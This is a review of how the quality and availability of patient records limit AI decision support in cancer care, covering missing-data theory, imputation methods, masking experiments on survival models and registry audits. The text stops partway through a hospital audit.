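# Data quality and availability as a limit on AI clinical decision support in oncology

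## What AI decision support in cancer care needs from patient records

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians predictions, warnings or recommendations about an individual patient. In oncology, it can estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, propose treatments that fit a guideline, or prompt a doctor to order a genetic test. Nearly all CDS software draws on the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. An EHR contains both structured data (defined fields with fixed codes or units) and unstructured data (free text, scans and PDFs). Hospitals use EHRs mainly to run care and send bills, as Ganta noted in *Operational Informatics in Cancer Centers* (2026). Much of the important information about a cancer is in free text that ordinary database queries cannot search.

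Grüger, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision Support in Oncology*, list the lack of high-quality data among the main reasons medicine has been slow to adopt AI for clinical decisions. The claim is plausible but hard to establish, because a system can also fail when its model is weak, its guideline is out of date, or clinicians ignore its output.

### The kinds of system

A prediction model calculates a probability from a fixed list of variables. Its developers fit it to past patients, whose records must include those variables and a reliable outcome. The model then needs the same variables for every new patient. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review by Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), describes a colorectal cancer model that Rosen and colleagues built from 18,403 patients in a national registry. The model predicts death within a year, and clinicians used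 the result to plan care around surgery. When tested on 806 other patients, it assigned a higher risk to the patient who died in about 79% of pairs in which one patient died and the other survived. Several cancer centres send similar predictions to oncologists to prompt a conversation about the patient's wishes.

Rule-based systems apply if-then rules that experts have taken from a guideline. OncoDoc2, a breast cancer system at the Tenon Hospital in Paris, is a decision tree. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* explains that clinicians answer its questions about the patient's history, general condition and tumour until they reach a recommendation. The doctor reads the record and can call the laboratory if an answer is missing. IBM's Watson for Oncology combined an expert-curated knowledge base with text-processing software, and sorted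 treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Watson accounts for 26 of the 59 studies that Wu, Aseem and colleagues reviewed in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026).

A case-based system searches for earlier patients who resemble the new one and shows how doctors treated them and what the outcomes were. It needs the new patient's details to find a match, and the earlier patients' treatments and outcomes for that match to be useful. Grüger and colleagues assessed whether the skin cancer records at University Hospital Münster in Germany could support such a system.

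Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on text, and they can read notes and write answers. They accept a clinic letter as it stands, which removes one old obstacle. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared LLM recommendations with those of specialists, each on between 10 and 171 patients. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and their contemporaries, several generations behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current ability. The evidence that they depend on their input is probably less out of date. In one lung cancer study, the model could fit its advice to the individual because the prompt included detailed patient variables, which someone must first have recorded.

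Many systems combine coded fields with free-text notes. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, a study at University Hospital Essen, took age, sex and tumour stage from coded fields and used an LLM to extract other illnesses from the notes.

### One patient's record

A scan of Anna Berg, an invented 68-year-old patient, shows a mass in her lung and several deposits in her liver. A biopsy confirms non-small cell lung cancer.

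Berg's cancer stage first appears in the prose of her scan and biopsy reports. The radiologist and pathologist may each use the TNM system, which grades the extent of the tumour (T), spread to lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). Tamm, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting cancer research on real-world data*, built software to extract these codes from colorectal cancer reports from English hospitals. They had to allow for lower-case letters, the letter O in place of a zero, and comments between the values. "T1" could also mean the first thoracic vertebra or a type of MRI image. Some reports described the disease without giving a code. Berg's radiologist does the same, writing "multiple liver metastases" and leaving the reader to infer M1.

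The stage becomes a coded value only when somebody reads these reports and enters it. Staff do this routinely for cancer registries, which are databases of cancer cases compiled from hospital records under fixed coding rules. At UNC Health in North Carolina, certified specialists enter each patient's demographics, diagnosis, first course of treatment and any recurrence, according to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*.

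Before treatment starts, Berg's case goes to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists that recommends treatment for individual patients. A molecular tumour board concentrates on genomic findings. The board wants her performance status, which helps doctors judge fitness for treatment and runs from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead) on the ECOG scale. Her oncologist would put her at 1, but whether that score reaches the record depends on local habit. Lamé, El Mejdani and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Cancer Patient Performance Status Documentation*, studied public university hospitals in and around Paris, whose shared data warehouse has no structured field for the score. In some of these hospitals a secretary takes the board's notes, in others the doctors do, and only some note templates have a space for the score. A doctor may simply write that the patient is in good overall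 condition, so a missing score does not mean that nobody assessed her.

Her biomarker result comes next. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the tumour or patient that guides treatment. An important one for Berg is a mutation in the EGFR gene, for which targeted drugs exist. An outside laboratory sequences the tumour and returns a PDF. Dolin, Heale and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the adequacy of the Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) Genomics*, object that such reports cover only a subset of the key variants, interpret them as of a single date, and give CDS software no structured data. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data between computer systems, has an extension for genomic results, but custom PDFs remain common.

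Berg, whose tumour has the mutation, takes a targeted drug for a year and switches to chemotherapy when the tumour grows. A system that advises on her third treatment needs that treatment history in order, but a registry on the UNC model would hold only the first course. *Real-time data in cancer registries* describes a test of automatic transfer from EHRs to a registry. The researchers had to reconstruct regimens with predefined rules because the EHRs did not record them systematically. *Real-World Insights into Stage I–III Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer in Spain*, a study of earlier-stage disease, drew only demographics and use of services from coded fields, and took all its data on treatments, biomarkers and other illnesses from free text.

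Whether the drugs worked is even harder to find. Clinical trials measure tumours on a fixed schedule under rules known as RECIST, but routine care mostly does not. In *Evaluation of Real-World Tumor Response Derived From Electronic Health Record Data Sources*, McKelvey, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) asked seven EHR data companies what they held on about 200 patients each, all with metastatic non-small cell lung cancer and on first-line chemotherapy. Only two companies could supply scans of diagnostic quality for an independent radiologist to read. Six had written scan reports for most of their patients. The most consistent source was the treating clinician's judgement in the notes, available for a median of 77.5% of patients. For Berg, then, "response" is a sentence in a clinic note, and there are many kinds of note. *Efficient and Accurate Extracting of Unstructured EHRs on Cancer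 Therapy Responses* lists at least 31 document types in the Mayo Clinic's EHR.

When a patient dies at home, her hospital may never learn the date. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared death records from two Texas health systems and the federal Death Master File, and was not limited to cancer patients. At least one source listed 19,691 people as dead, and all three listed 209 of them. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* found that among seriously ill patients who had died, the EHR still did not mark 19% as dead an average of a year and a half later. Staff had known about some of these deaths, but the information was not in the right field.

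### Dimensions of data quality

Grüger and colleagues drew a list of quality criteria from earlier literature. Five of them matter most for a record like Berg's.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example from Berg's record |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The share of expected values that are present | The board's note gives her stage and EGFR result but no performance status |
| Accuracy | The recorded value matches the patient's true state | A letter calls her EGFR-negative, though the laboratory found a mutation |
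| Consistency | Sources that describe the same fact agree | The registry has stage IV, the hospital's problem list stage III |
| Timeliness | The value still describes the patient when the decision falls due | The latest ECOG score is 1, from six months before she became largely bedbound |
| Structure | The value sits in a defined field with a fixed code or unit | Her EGFR result exists only inside a PDF |

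Completeness can be judged only once someone has specified what a record should contain. A patient's record may have everything needed for billing and still lack the information needed to choose a drug. In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, researchers could not recover an overall stage from 76% of 38,841 Japanese hospital documents. That figure alone does not show that the patients' records were incomplete, because many clinic notes don't need to restate the stage.

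Some dimensions are also easier to check than others. Structure is visible at a glance. Checking consistency requires two sources. Grüger and colleagues could compare the hospital's data with its registry export, and *Validity and timeliness of cancer diagnosis data* reports that an English research study and the national registry agreed on overall stage for 171 of 235 patients. Such comparisons reveal conflicts but not which source is correct. Measuring accuracy requires an independent reference standard, and the Münster team could not do it because they had none. Software can check whether values are plausible, for instance whether a date of birth precedes a date of diagnosis, but it would miss a wrong ECOG score of 1 because that value is plausible.

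### Quality and availability

Patient data can be correct and current but still unavailable to a decision support system. Grüger and colleagues worked with skin cancer specialists to identify 41 items that bear on treatment decisions, then looked for each one in the hospital's systems. The registry export held 13 of them as coded data. Another 20 were in the hospital information system, 5 as coded data and 15 as free text. The remaining 8, including quality of life, willingness to travel and the wish to have children, were in neither system, even though the forms for the five patients studied contained 2.2 million data fields. The study involved only a handful of dermatologists and these five patients at one centre, so the proportions may not carry over to lung cancer.

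Some values are missing because nobody measured them, and better record-keeping would not have supplied them. If Berg's record has no EGFR result, perhaps nobody ordered the test. In *Late-Stage Presentation and Diagnostic Gaps in Romanian Lung Cancer Patients*, biomarker results were unavailable for more than three quarters of patients at one centre, where only a minority had molecular testing.

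Other values are recorded where software cannot reach them, as in the laboratory's PDF. Documents can also fail to transfer between systems. In the data warehouse, 4.7% of the Paris patients had no relevant document, and Lamé and colleagues suspect that some of the missing documents were never transferred from the hospital software.

Developers also have difficulty getting access to complete records. Researchers in Münster needed each patient's consent specifically for their project, and had to replace names and addresses before the data left the hospital. If a patient has a biopsy at one hospital and chemotherapy at another, neither record may show the whole course of care. American providers use customised versions of electronic health record software from more than 40 vendors, according to *Real-World Data Quality Framework for Oncology Time to Treatment Discontinuation Use Case*, and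 these systems cannot yet fully exchange records.

### Where poor data enter

Bad data cause different problems depending on when they reach a system. During training, they teach the model something false. If Berg's hospital never learns of her death, a survival model may count her as a survivor. Missing values can also mislead a model. Lamé and colleagues found that 25% of patients with a performance status recorded near diagnosis died within a year, compared with 12% of those without one, probably because doctors record the score more often for sicker patients. A model could learn to treat the presence of a score as a sign of danger, then predict poorly once a hospital starts scoring every patient. The harm from a missing value therefore depends on why it is missing, which statisticians call the missingness mechanism.

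In clinical use, even a sound model can be given poor data about a patient. One study of Oncoguide, a Dutch decision-tree system, excluded 16.6% of cases because the clinical information was insufficient. Wu and colleagues report agreement with tumour boards above 88% in that study, but this figure covers only the cases with enough data to run. The Essen researchers likewise left out 205 lung and colon cancer patients whose age, sex or stage was missing, and such exclusions keep the effect of incomplete records out of the reported results.

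Poor data can also corrupt the reference standard, the answer against which researchers score a system. This is usually an expert's review of the chart, but studies also use registry entries or the tumour board's decision. If the registrar wrongly coded Berg as stage III, an LLM that correctly extracted stage IV would be marked wrong. Board decisions can also be poorly documented. At Münster, doctors did not always record why they chose a treatment. In *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Documentation*, researchers dropped breast cancer patients from a survival analysis because almost none had a documented board discussion. A system can also look mistaken for recommending a drug that the patient refused for reasons not recorded in any field.

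### What would make data quality the limiting factor

A low score does not show that poor records caused it, and the studies in Wu and colleagues' review include clear cases of other causes. In South Korea, Watson's agreement with doctors on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurance began to cover biologic drugs. Watson kept recommending the older regimens, and nothing suggests that the patients' records had got worse. In a Dutch test of Oncoguide on colorectal cancer, 92% of the disagreements concerned patients for whom the guideline had no recommendation. Agreement also depends on the model. Given identical information on 20 breast cancer cases, GPT-4 matched the board in 60% and Google's Bard in 20%. Advice can also fail to change decisions. Ganta describes a surgical risk alert that 75% of providers thought well timed, but only 29% said it influenced their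 decision to operate.

Some evidence suggests that missing data limits Watson's performance. Its recommendations for lung cancer matched doctors' choices less often when EGFR had not been measured, although untested patients may differ from tested ones in other ways. A Korean breast cancer study provides stronger evidence because it isolates the effect of one input. Researchers ran Watson on 95 patients with and without the result of a gene expression assay, and adding the result raised the specificity of its advice, judged against actual practice, from 21.4% to 80%. However, this gain came from ordering an extra test rather than from repairing an existing record.

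A convincing case that data quality limits these systems would build on that design. Researchers would take one system and one group of patients, correct or restore values in the record, and show that the advice improves on a measure that does not depend on the faulty record. They would also need to show that the same defects are common in ordinary charts, in values that decide treatment. The gain would have to exceed what a better model, a current guideline or a redesigned workflow achieves with the chart left as it is. The answer may well differ by type of defect, because a stronger model may be able to read Berg's EGFR result out of a PDF but cannot recover a performance status that her oncologist never wrote down.

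## Statistical theory and simulations of missing and wrong data

Repairing real records to see whether the AI's advice improves is slow and expensive. In a simulation, researchers instead start with complete data, remove or alter some of the values, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Because they know every original value, they can calculate exactly how much the changes affected the predictions. But they have to decide how the values go missing, and hospitals may lose them in other ways.

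In an early study from 2006, Sharique Hasan and Rema Padman of Carnegie Mellon University used a computer simulation to examine how data quality affects the accuracy of clinical decision support. In a 2007 follow-up, *On Data Quality and Risk in Guideline Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they argued that the risk from poor data is hard to measure because it depends on several interrelated factors, and proposed a probabilistic model of how far a decision-maker trusts the data. Most of the later theory concerns prediction models, with particular emphasis on why values are missing.

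### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing. If a software fault deletes every performance status score entered on one day, the gaps have nothing to do with the patients. The scores are missing completely at random (MCAR), and the patients who still have one are a smaller but representative sample.

Suppose instead that doctors score patients over 75 more often than younger ones, and that within each age group the chance of being scored does not depend on the patient's fitness. The scores are then called missing at random (MAR), a misleading name because the gaps follow a pattern. An analyst can correct for this pattern because it depends only on age, which is in the record.

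Doctors may also leave the score out because a patient is plainly fit. Scores of 0 are then missing more often than scores of 2, even among patients of the same age. These scores are missing not at random (MNAR), because the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. Biomarker results can also be MNAR, for instance if a clinic types positive EGFR results into a coded field and leaves the negative ones in the PDF.

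An analyst cannot tell MAR from MNAR using the dataset alone, because the difference depends on the unrecorded values. In the Paris hospitals, patients with a recorded score died more often than those without one. This rules out MCAR, but either MAR or MNAR could explain it. Someone who knows how the doctors fill in their notes is best placed to judge which is more likely.

The missingness mechanism can also change when a model moves from development to use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen without anyone changing their behaviour. If doctors skip a breathing test in patients who look gravely ill, missing results are associated with early death. The developer knows which past patients died and can adjust for this, so the data are MAR. In the clinic, nobody yet knows which patients will die early, so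 nobody can make that adjustment and the data are MNAR.

Staff habits also change, sometimes because of the model itself. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of family doctors who measure cholesterol only in patients they already worry about. Once they learn that cholesterol predicts disease, they may measure it in more patients, so a missing result no longer signals low risk. Groenwold thinks this is more likely with a printed score chart, which lists its predictors, than with software that runs in the background.

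Data can go missing for reasons unrelated to the model. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, used ciclosporin, an immune-suppressing drug, as one of their predictors at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Doctors there rarely ordered it after 2017, so the variable was largely missing from then on.

### What gaps and errors do to the figures

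Three invented cases show how quickly ordinary gaps add up.

Suppose a model needs five values, each present for 90% of patients. If the gaps are independent, 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of patients have all five. A hospital could therefore report 90% completeness for every field and still lack a full set for about four patients in ten. If the gaps are not independent, the share with a full set could range from 50%, when no patient lacks more than one value, to 90%, when the same patients lack all five. Real gaps probably cluster, since one lost document can remove several values.

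Hypothetical example 2 has 1,000 patients, of whom 150 carry a mutation. Doctors test 135 of the carriers (90%), and 20% of those results reach a coded field, so a search of the coded fields finds 27 carriers. An analyst who reads every blank as negative misclassifies the other 123. Of those, 15 were never tested and 108 have a result elsewhere, such as in a PDF. Software that could read every document would recover the 108 but not the 15.

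The error is easy to overlook because the analyst's rule still gives the right answer for 877 of the 1,000 patients. Leaving out the blanks would give the true rate if doctors test carriers and non-carriers equally often and their results are equally likely to be coded. In that case, 180 patients have a coded result, and 27 of them, or 15%, are positive.

In a third hypothetical example, 300 of another 1,000 patients die within a year, but the hospital learns of only 240 of the deaths (80%). Its records therefore show a mortality of 24% instead of 30%. A model fitted to these records would understate the average risk by a fifth, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the error. The calculation assumes that the records list no living patient as dead and that the analyst counts everyone without a recorded death as a survivor.

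Missing deaths at different rates across patient groups does more harm than missing them at the same rate in every group. If a hospital records 90% of deaths among patients who live nearby and 60% among those who live far away, two groups with the same 30% mortality appear to have 27% and 18%. A model trained on these records would wrongly associate living far from the hospital with a lower risk of death.

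Values can also be present but wrong. Suppose a researcher uses tumour diameter to predict some outcome, and each recorded diameter $W$ equals the true diameter $X$ plus a random error $U$. If the true slope, meaning the change in the outcome for each extra millimetre, is $\beta$, the researcher will on average find a flatter slope:

$$\beta_{\text{observed}} = \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_U^2}$$

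Here $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true diameters and $\sigma_U^2$ is the variance of the errors. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. If the standard deviation is 20 mm for the true diameters and 10 mm for the errors, $\lambda$ is 400/500, or 0.8, and a true slope of 0.50 appears as 0.40.

The formula holds for a linear model with a single predictor, provided the errors average zero, do not depend on the true value, and are unrelated to the outcome once the true value is known. It is only approximate in logistic and survival models. With several correlated predictors, error in one also distorts the slopes of the others, sometimes upwards.

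Performance status does not meet these conditions. If a patient's true score is 0, any error must make the recorded score too high. An old score copied into a new note tends to be too low, making the patient look fitter than they are, because patients with advancing cancer mostly get worse.

Attenuation does no harm to prediction by itself, because the flatter slope is the correct one for data with that amount of noise. Predictions become biased when the model is applied to data with a different amount of noise. A model built on careful research measurements will make predictions that are too extreme when applied to rough clinic measurements, and one built on clinic measurements will make predictions that are not extreme enough when applied to research measurements.

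### Ways of handling a gap

A model may predict survival from age, stage and performance status, but a new patient's performance status may be missing. What the software can do for that patient depends on how the developer handled missing values in past patients' data.

In complete-case analysis, the developer deletes every past patient with a gap and fits the model to the rest. With the five fields of the first example, that would discard 41% of patients. The remaining data still give unbiased estimates under MCAR, and in some cases where missingness depends on the predictors but not on the outcome. The model cannot make a prediction for a new patient until somebody supplies the missing value. Waiting for it may be the best option if a doctor can assess it in a minute, but is of little use if it comes from a genetic test that takes weeks.

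A cruder option is to fill each gap with the average of the recorded values, or with the most common category. The software can do this instantly for one patient, but it would fill in the same performance status for a 45-year-old with early disease and an 85-year-old with metastases.

Single regression imputation gives a better estimate. The developer fits an equation that predicts performance status from age and stage, fills each gap with its prediction, and then fits the survival model to the completed data. The software stores both the imputation equation and the survival model. For the new patient, it uses the equation to estimate performance status and enters the result into the survival model. The developer must leave the outcome out of the imputation equation, since nobody knows it yet for a new patient and including it would also bias the model. The drawback is that the survival model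 treats the estimates as measured values.

Multiple imputation accounts for uncertainty about the missing values. The developer makes several copies of the dataset, fills the gaps in each with separately drawn plausible values, fits the model to each copy and combines the results. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, describes this as the approach statisticians usually recommend. The guide adds that single imputation can perform well, though multiple imputation tends to be more stable.

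Here the outcome does belong in the imputation model, because random draws without it weaken the link between predictor and outcome. But the outcome is unknown in the clinic. A version without the outcome can run on one new patient if the software has the developer's imputation models. Gao and colleagues did this by averaging predictions over ten imputed copies. This approach takes more computing than the simpler methods, and many published models come without the necessary files.

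A missing-value indicator lets a model use the fact that a value is missing. The developer fills every gap with a fixed number and adds a yes-or-no variable that marks where the gaps were. The model then learns a separate weight for "no score recorded". This method is easy to apply to a single patient.

In the last method, the developer fits a separate model, called a pattern sub-model, for each combination of available values, so no gaps need to be filled. The software uses the model that matches the values available for the new patient. Two predictors require four models: one with both, one for each alone, and one with neither, which gives every patient missing both values the average risk of that group. The number of models doubles with each predictor that can be missing, so ten require 1,024, and some combinations will have too few past patients to fit a reliable model.

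### When a gap carries information

Researchers usually compare these methods by their concordance index, or C-index. Among all pairs of patients in which it is clear who died first, this is the share in which the model assigned that patient the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose patient A dies at 6 months, B dies at 14 months, and the hospital loses touch with C, still alive, at 10 months. The pairs A–B and A–C count because A died while the other patient was alive, but B–C doesn't because C may have died before or after B. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death within a year, the C-index equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

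The C-index depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so a model that halved every patient's predicted risk would keep the same C-index. The missing deaths in the third example could have a similar effect, lowering all the predicted risks by a fifth while leaving their order almost unchanged. Researchers therefore also need to check calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies.

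Groenwold used artificial data on 20,000 people to show how both measures change with the missingness mechanism. A model with one predictor and no missing values had a C-index of 0.663. Groenwold then removed the predictor's value for about half the people, mostly those at lower risk, and added a missing-value indicator. The C-index rose to 0.699 because missingness was informative about a second risk factor that the model did not include.

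When the same model was applied to new data with half of the values missing purely by chance, its C-index fell to 0.541. With no missing values in the new data, the C-index returned to 0.663, but the model overestimated risk by about ten percentage points on average. Its developer had, in effect, used people whose doctors were already worried to estimate what a measured value implies about risk.

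Performance with multiple imputation stayed at 0.663 when the gaps were random. This figure overstates how well the method works, because the imputation used the outcome to fill the gaps.

In real hospital data, a missing-data indicator can improve predictions as long as the reasons values are missing stay the same. Gao and colleagues predicted bloodstream infections in patients with central venous catheters, using 30,862 periods of catheter use in 2012 and 2013. They randomly split the data into development and test sets 100 times. At its best, the indicator method reached an average AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling in the median or most common value and 0.768 for regression imputation. These differences are small, and the random splits drew both sets from the same hospital and the same two years, so there was little risk that a change in why values were missing would undermine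 the indicator method.

*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation modelled on health records of falls in older adults, found no overall benefit from adding indicators for missing values. Its imputation got 45% to 60% of the yes-or-no values wrong, which may have affected the result. For a cancer centre, indicators are attractive if the reasons for missing data will stay the same, but risky if the new system is likely to make doctors record more.

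### Matching development to use

Developers often handle missing data one way when they build a model and another way when they validate it on new patients, and clinics may use a third. Tsvetanova and colleagues investigated which combinations of methods are compatible. They call methods compatible if the one used in development makes the model perform almost as well in the clinic as the true model would, and the one used in validation accurately estimates that performance.

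The researchers generated 200,000 artificial patients with two predictors and an outcome that occurred in 20% of them, then used half to build models and half to validate them. Only the first predictor had missing values, and these followed five patterns. In the simplest, values were missing at random, regardless of any variable. In the other four, whether a value was missing depended on the second predictor, either alone or together with the missing value itself, the outcome, or both. The pattern could differ between the model-building and validation halves. The researchers also varied the share of missing values (10%, 20% or 50%), the type of predictor, its effect on the outcome and the correlation between the two predictors. They ran each of the resulting 600 scenarios 100 times.

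For models meant to be used only when every value is present, multiple imputation that included the outcome worked well in both development and validation, provided that missingness did not depend on the missing value itself. When missingness depended on that value and the second predictor, complete-case analysis and pattern sub-models still produced good models, but no method of handling missing data in validation gave an unbiased estimate of their performance. When missingness also depended on the outcome, every imputation method produced a worse model and every validation was biased. So if doctors leave out performance status because a patient is fit, a hospital may be unable to learn from its incomplete records how a model would perform on complete ones.

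For models meant to be used with missing data, the safest course was to handle the missing data by the same method in development, validation and the clinic. The researchers acknowledge that the result for validation follows from their definition of bias. They defined it as the difference from performance under the clinic's method, so using that method in validation gives zero bias. The result for development does not follow from this definition. Models developed with one method and used with another were generally less well calibrated.

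Bias in validation depended mainly on how the researchers handled missing data during validation, regardless of what the developer had done earlier. A hospital testing an existing model should therefore handle missing data exactly as its software will in daily use.

Published studies often break this rule, for instance by using multiple imputation to validate a model that will fill gaps with averages in practice. Similarly, the British heart-risk calculator QRISK was developed using multiple imputation that included the outcome, but it fills gaps with averages when in use. Tsvetanova and colleagues would ideally use separate models for patients with complete and incomplete data. For models that must handle missing data, they recommend regression imputation or pattern sub-models, which are easy to run on new patients.

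They also tried the methods on real data from 6,600 patients who had lung tissue removed in Manchester or Liverpool between 2012 and 2018, most of them for confirmed or suspected cancer. The models used 12 predictors to estimate the risk of dying within 90 days, and 204 patients (3.1%) did. A test of how well the lungs absorb gas was missing for 1,208 patients, a blood measure of kidney function for 606, body mass index for 569, performance status for 103 and sex for 6. If those gaps were independent, about two thirds of the patients would have had all five values.

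The researchers built models on 100 random resamples of the data and validated them on the original set. If a clinic planned to use either regression imputation or multiple imputation, validating with either one gave nearly correct estimates of performance. Filling in averages, using only complete cases or using pattern sub-models gave quite different estimates. The choice between regression and multiple imputation mattered less than it had in the simulation.

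This was a mild test because the registry had already dropped every variable with more than 20% of its values missing, and the models were tested on the same patients used to develop them, so the mechanism behind the missing data could not change. The simulation was also limited, as it used only two predictors and no machine-learning methods. It shows that mismatched methods can mislead, but not how much they mislead in a typical oncology model.

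### Hiding data from cancer survival models

Other researchers have removed some of the input data from larger models that combine several sources, such as microscope slides of the tumour and measurements of its genes. Most of these experiments use The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public research collection.

In *MUST*, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained a model on complete slide and genetic data from 2,651 TCGA patients with bladder, breast, brain, lung or uterine cancer, then withheld one source at prediction. The average C-index was 0.742 with both sources, 0.739 without the slides and 0.716 without the genetic data. The model separates the information the two sources share from what is unique to each. When one is missing, it recovers the shared part from the other and generates a plausible substitute for the rest. An older method, SMIL, fell from 0.719 to 0.624 without the genetic data, which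 suggests that much of the drop in performance from missing data can come from the model's design.

Missing data during training also reduces performance surprisingly little. In *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities*, Xing, Mo and colleagues (2026) used slides and gene activity from four TCGA cohorts. They hid the two sources at a combined rate of 60%, for example 30% of each. Their method makes a separate prediction from each source and weights it by the strength of its evidence. A missing source gets no weight, and the model's uncertainty estimate rises.

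| Cancer | Nothing hidden in training, tested with both sources | 60% hidden in training, tested with both sources | 60% hidden, tested with slides only | 60% hidden, tested with gene activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.740 | 0.715 | 0.686 | 0.693 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.655 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.603 |
| Stomach | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.530 |
| Kidney | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.793 | 0.648 |

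When both sources were available at testing, hiding 60% in training lowered the C-index by no more than 0.05, and the C-index for stomach cancer rose. The Brier score, which measures the squared difference between predicted probabilities and what happened, hardly changed. But the C-indices varied between rounds of testing by more than most of these differences, so the small gains and losses may be noise. The kidney cancer results are more informative, because the model did well with slides alone and much worse with gene activity alone, which the percentage of missing data would not have predicted.

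*A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (Zanitti, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) has the flattest curve of performance against missing data. The study used clinical data, slides, gene activity and DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active) from 475 patients with lung adenocarcinoma and 446 with squamous cell lung cancer. Its model compresses each source into a short numerical summary and learns to give similar summaries to data from the same patient. When the researchers hid between 10% and 90% of the non-clinical data, the C-index in adenocarcinoma stayed between about 0.64 and 0.67, with no steady decline.

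One reason is that the hidden data had added little or nothing. With clinical data alone, the model scored 0.669 in adenocarcinoma, compared with 0.651 with all four sources. In squamous cell cancer, the extra sources raised the score only from 0.557 to 0.575. The researchers never hid the clinical data, which included age, stage, smoking and basic treatment, because they considered these the most reliably available. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a survival model can do without expensive laboratory data, but it did not test the effect of a missing stage or treatment history.

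In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) tested a model on data with a gap that arose in practice. They trained it on data for 197 mutations from 470 TCGA patients with squamous cell lung cancer, then applied it to 102 patients from a US centre whose test covered only 22 of those mutations, so data on the other 175 (89%) were missing for every patient there. SHIFT handles each gene separately and ignores the missing ones. During training, the researchers also hid a random share of the genes, up to half, so that the model would not depend on any fixed set.

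SHIFT's C-index at the US centre was 0.570. Cox regression, a standard survival method from 1972, did equally well when the researchers filled the gaps with averages. Its score fell to 0.496, no better than guessing, when they used values from the most similar training patients instead. The choice of filling method mattered more than the choice between SHIFT and Cox regression. SHIFT scored 0.602 on 101 other patients whose data covered all 197 mutations, but because these were different people, the difference does not measure the effect of the missing genes.

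Adding US patients with incomplete data to the training set raised the result from 0.602 to 0.629, which suggests that developers need not exclude such patients. The gain appeared when the researchers averaged the predictions of all five versions of their model, but disappeared when they averaged only the best three.

Hiding genes during training also helped when no data were missing. In a German group of 138 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, it raised the C-index from 0.501 to 0.567. The deliberate gaps seem to keep a model from relying too much on details of its training data.

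### From random masking to the clinic

These experiments suggest that accuracy does not fall in proportion to the share of missing data. Different sources often contain overlapping information about the same tumour, and a model trained on incomplete data can learn to use whichever sources are available. But some of the stability is due to low accuracy at the start, since a model with a C-index of 0.57 is only slightly better than chance (0.5) and has little accuracy to lose.

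Random masking also creates gaps that are MCAR by design. In a clinic, a missing biopsy may mean that the patient was too frail for one, and a missing score may mean that the doctor saw no cause for concern. Kim and Hwang started from complete data and hid values artificially to keep such "clinical artifacts" out of the experiment. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but hospitals have to deal with those artefacts. Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that their random masking in training does not match the fixed pattern of gaps at a real centre, which measures some genes and never others.

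Experiments that begin with complete data, like the Essen study, leave out patients with missing data, who may be the majority. Zanitti and colleagues cite a study of many cancers in which only 35.9% of patients had all the required types of data.

The masked values are also clearly marked as missing, and the rest are treated as correct. The models never received an outdated performance status or a blank that looked like a negative test. The outcomes can be imperfect too. TCGA does not document the cause of death for individual lung cancer patients, so Zanitti and colleagues had to use an approximation of death from the disease.

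Finally, predicting survival is a different task from choosing a treatment. Hiding Berg's EGFR result might barely change how a model ranks her predicted survival among other patients, because her stage and general condition also predict how long she will live. But a system that recommends drugs would lose the result that decides her first treatment, and none of these experiments measured that loss.

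## Audits of what cancer records and registries contain

Unlike experiments that hide values from a complete dataset, audits examine real records to see which values are there, where they are stored and whether other sources agree with them. The score depends heavily on which values the auditors look for. *Quality of Cancer-Related Clinical Coding in Primary Care in North Central London* (2026) covered items from across cancer care, from prevention to life after treatment. The team doubted that family doctors routinely coded some of these items, but included them because nobody had checked. The same records would probably score better against a short list of basic facts, such as the diagnosis and its date.

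### One hospital, item by item

Grüger and colleagues at Münster drew their list from three dermatologists specialised in oncology. Each named the 20 facts about a patient that most affect their choice of treatment and scored each fact from 1 to 10. The specialists then settled their differences in two workshops, which produced 41 relevant items and an agreed ranking of the 20 most important. Tumour stage came top with a score of 10. Age scored 8, family planning 6 and the patient's compliance with treatment 4.

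The researchers then searched for the 41 items in everything the hospital held on five patients. This came to 171 hospital cases, 7,656 laboratory values and 43,570 electronic forms, or 8,714 forms per patient on average.

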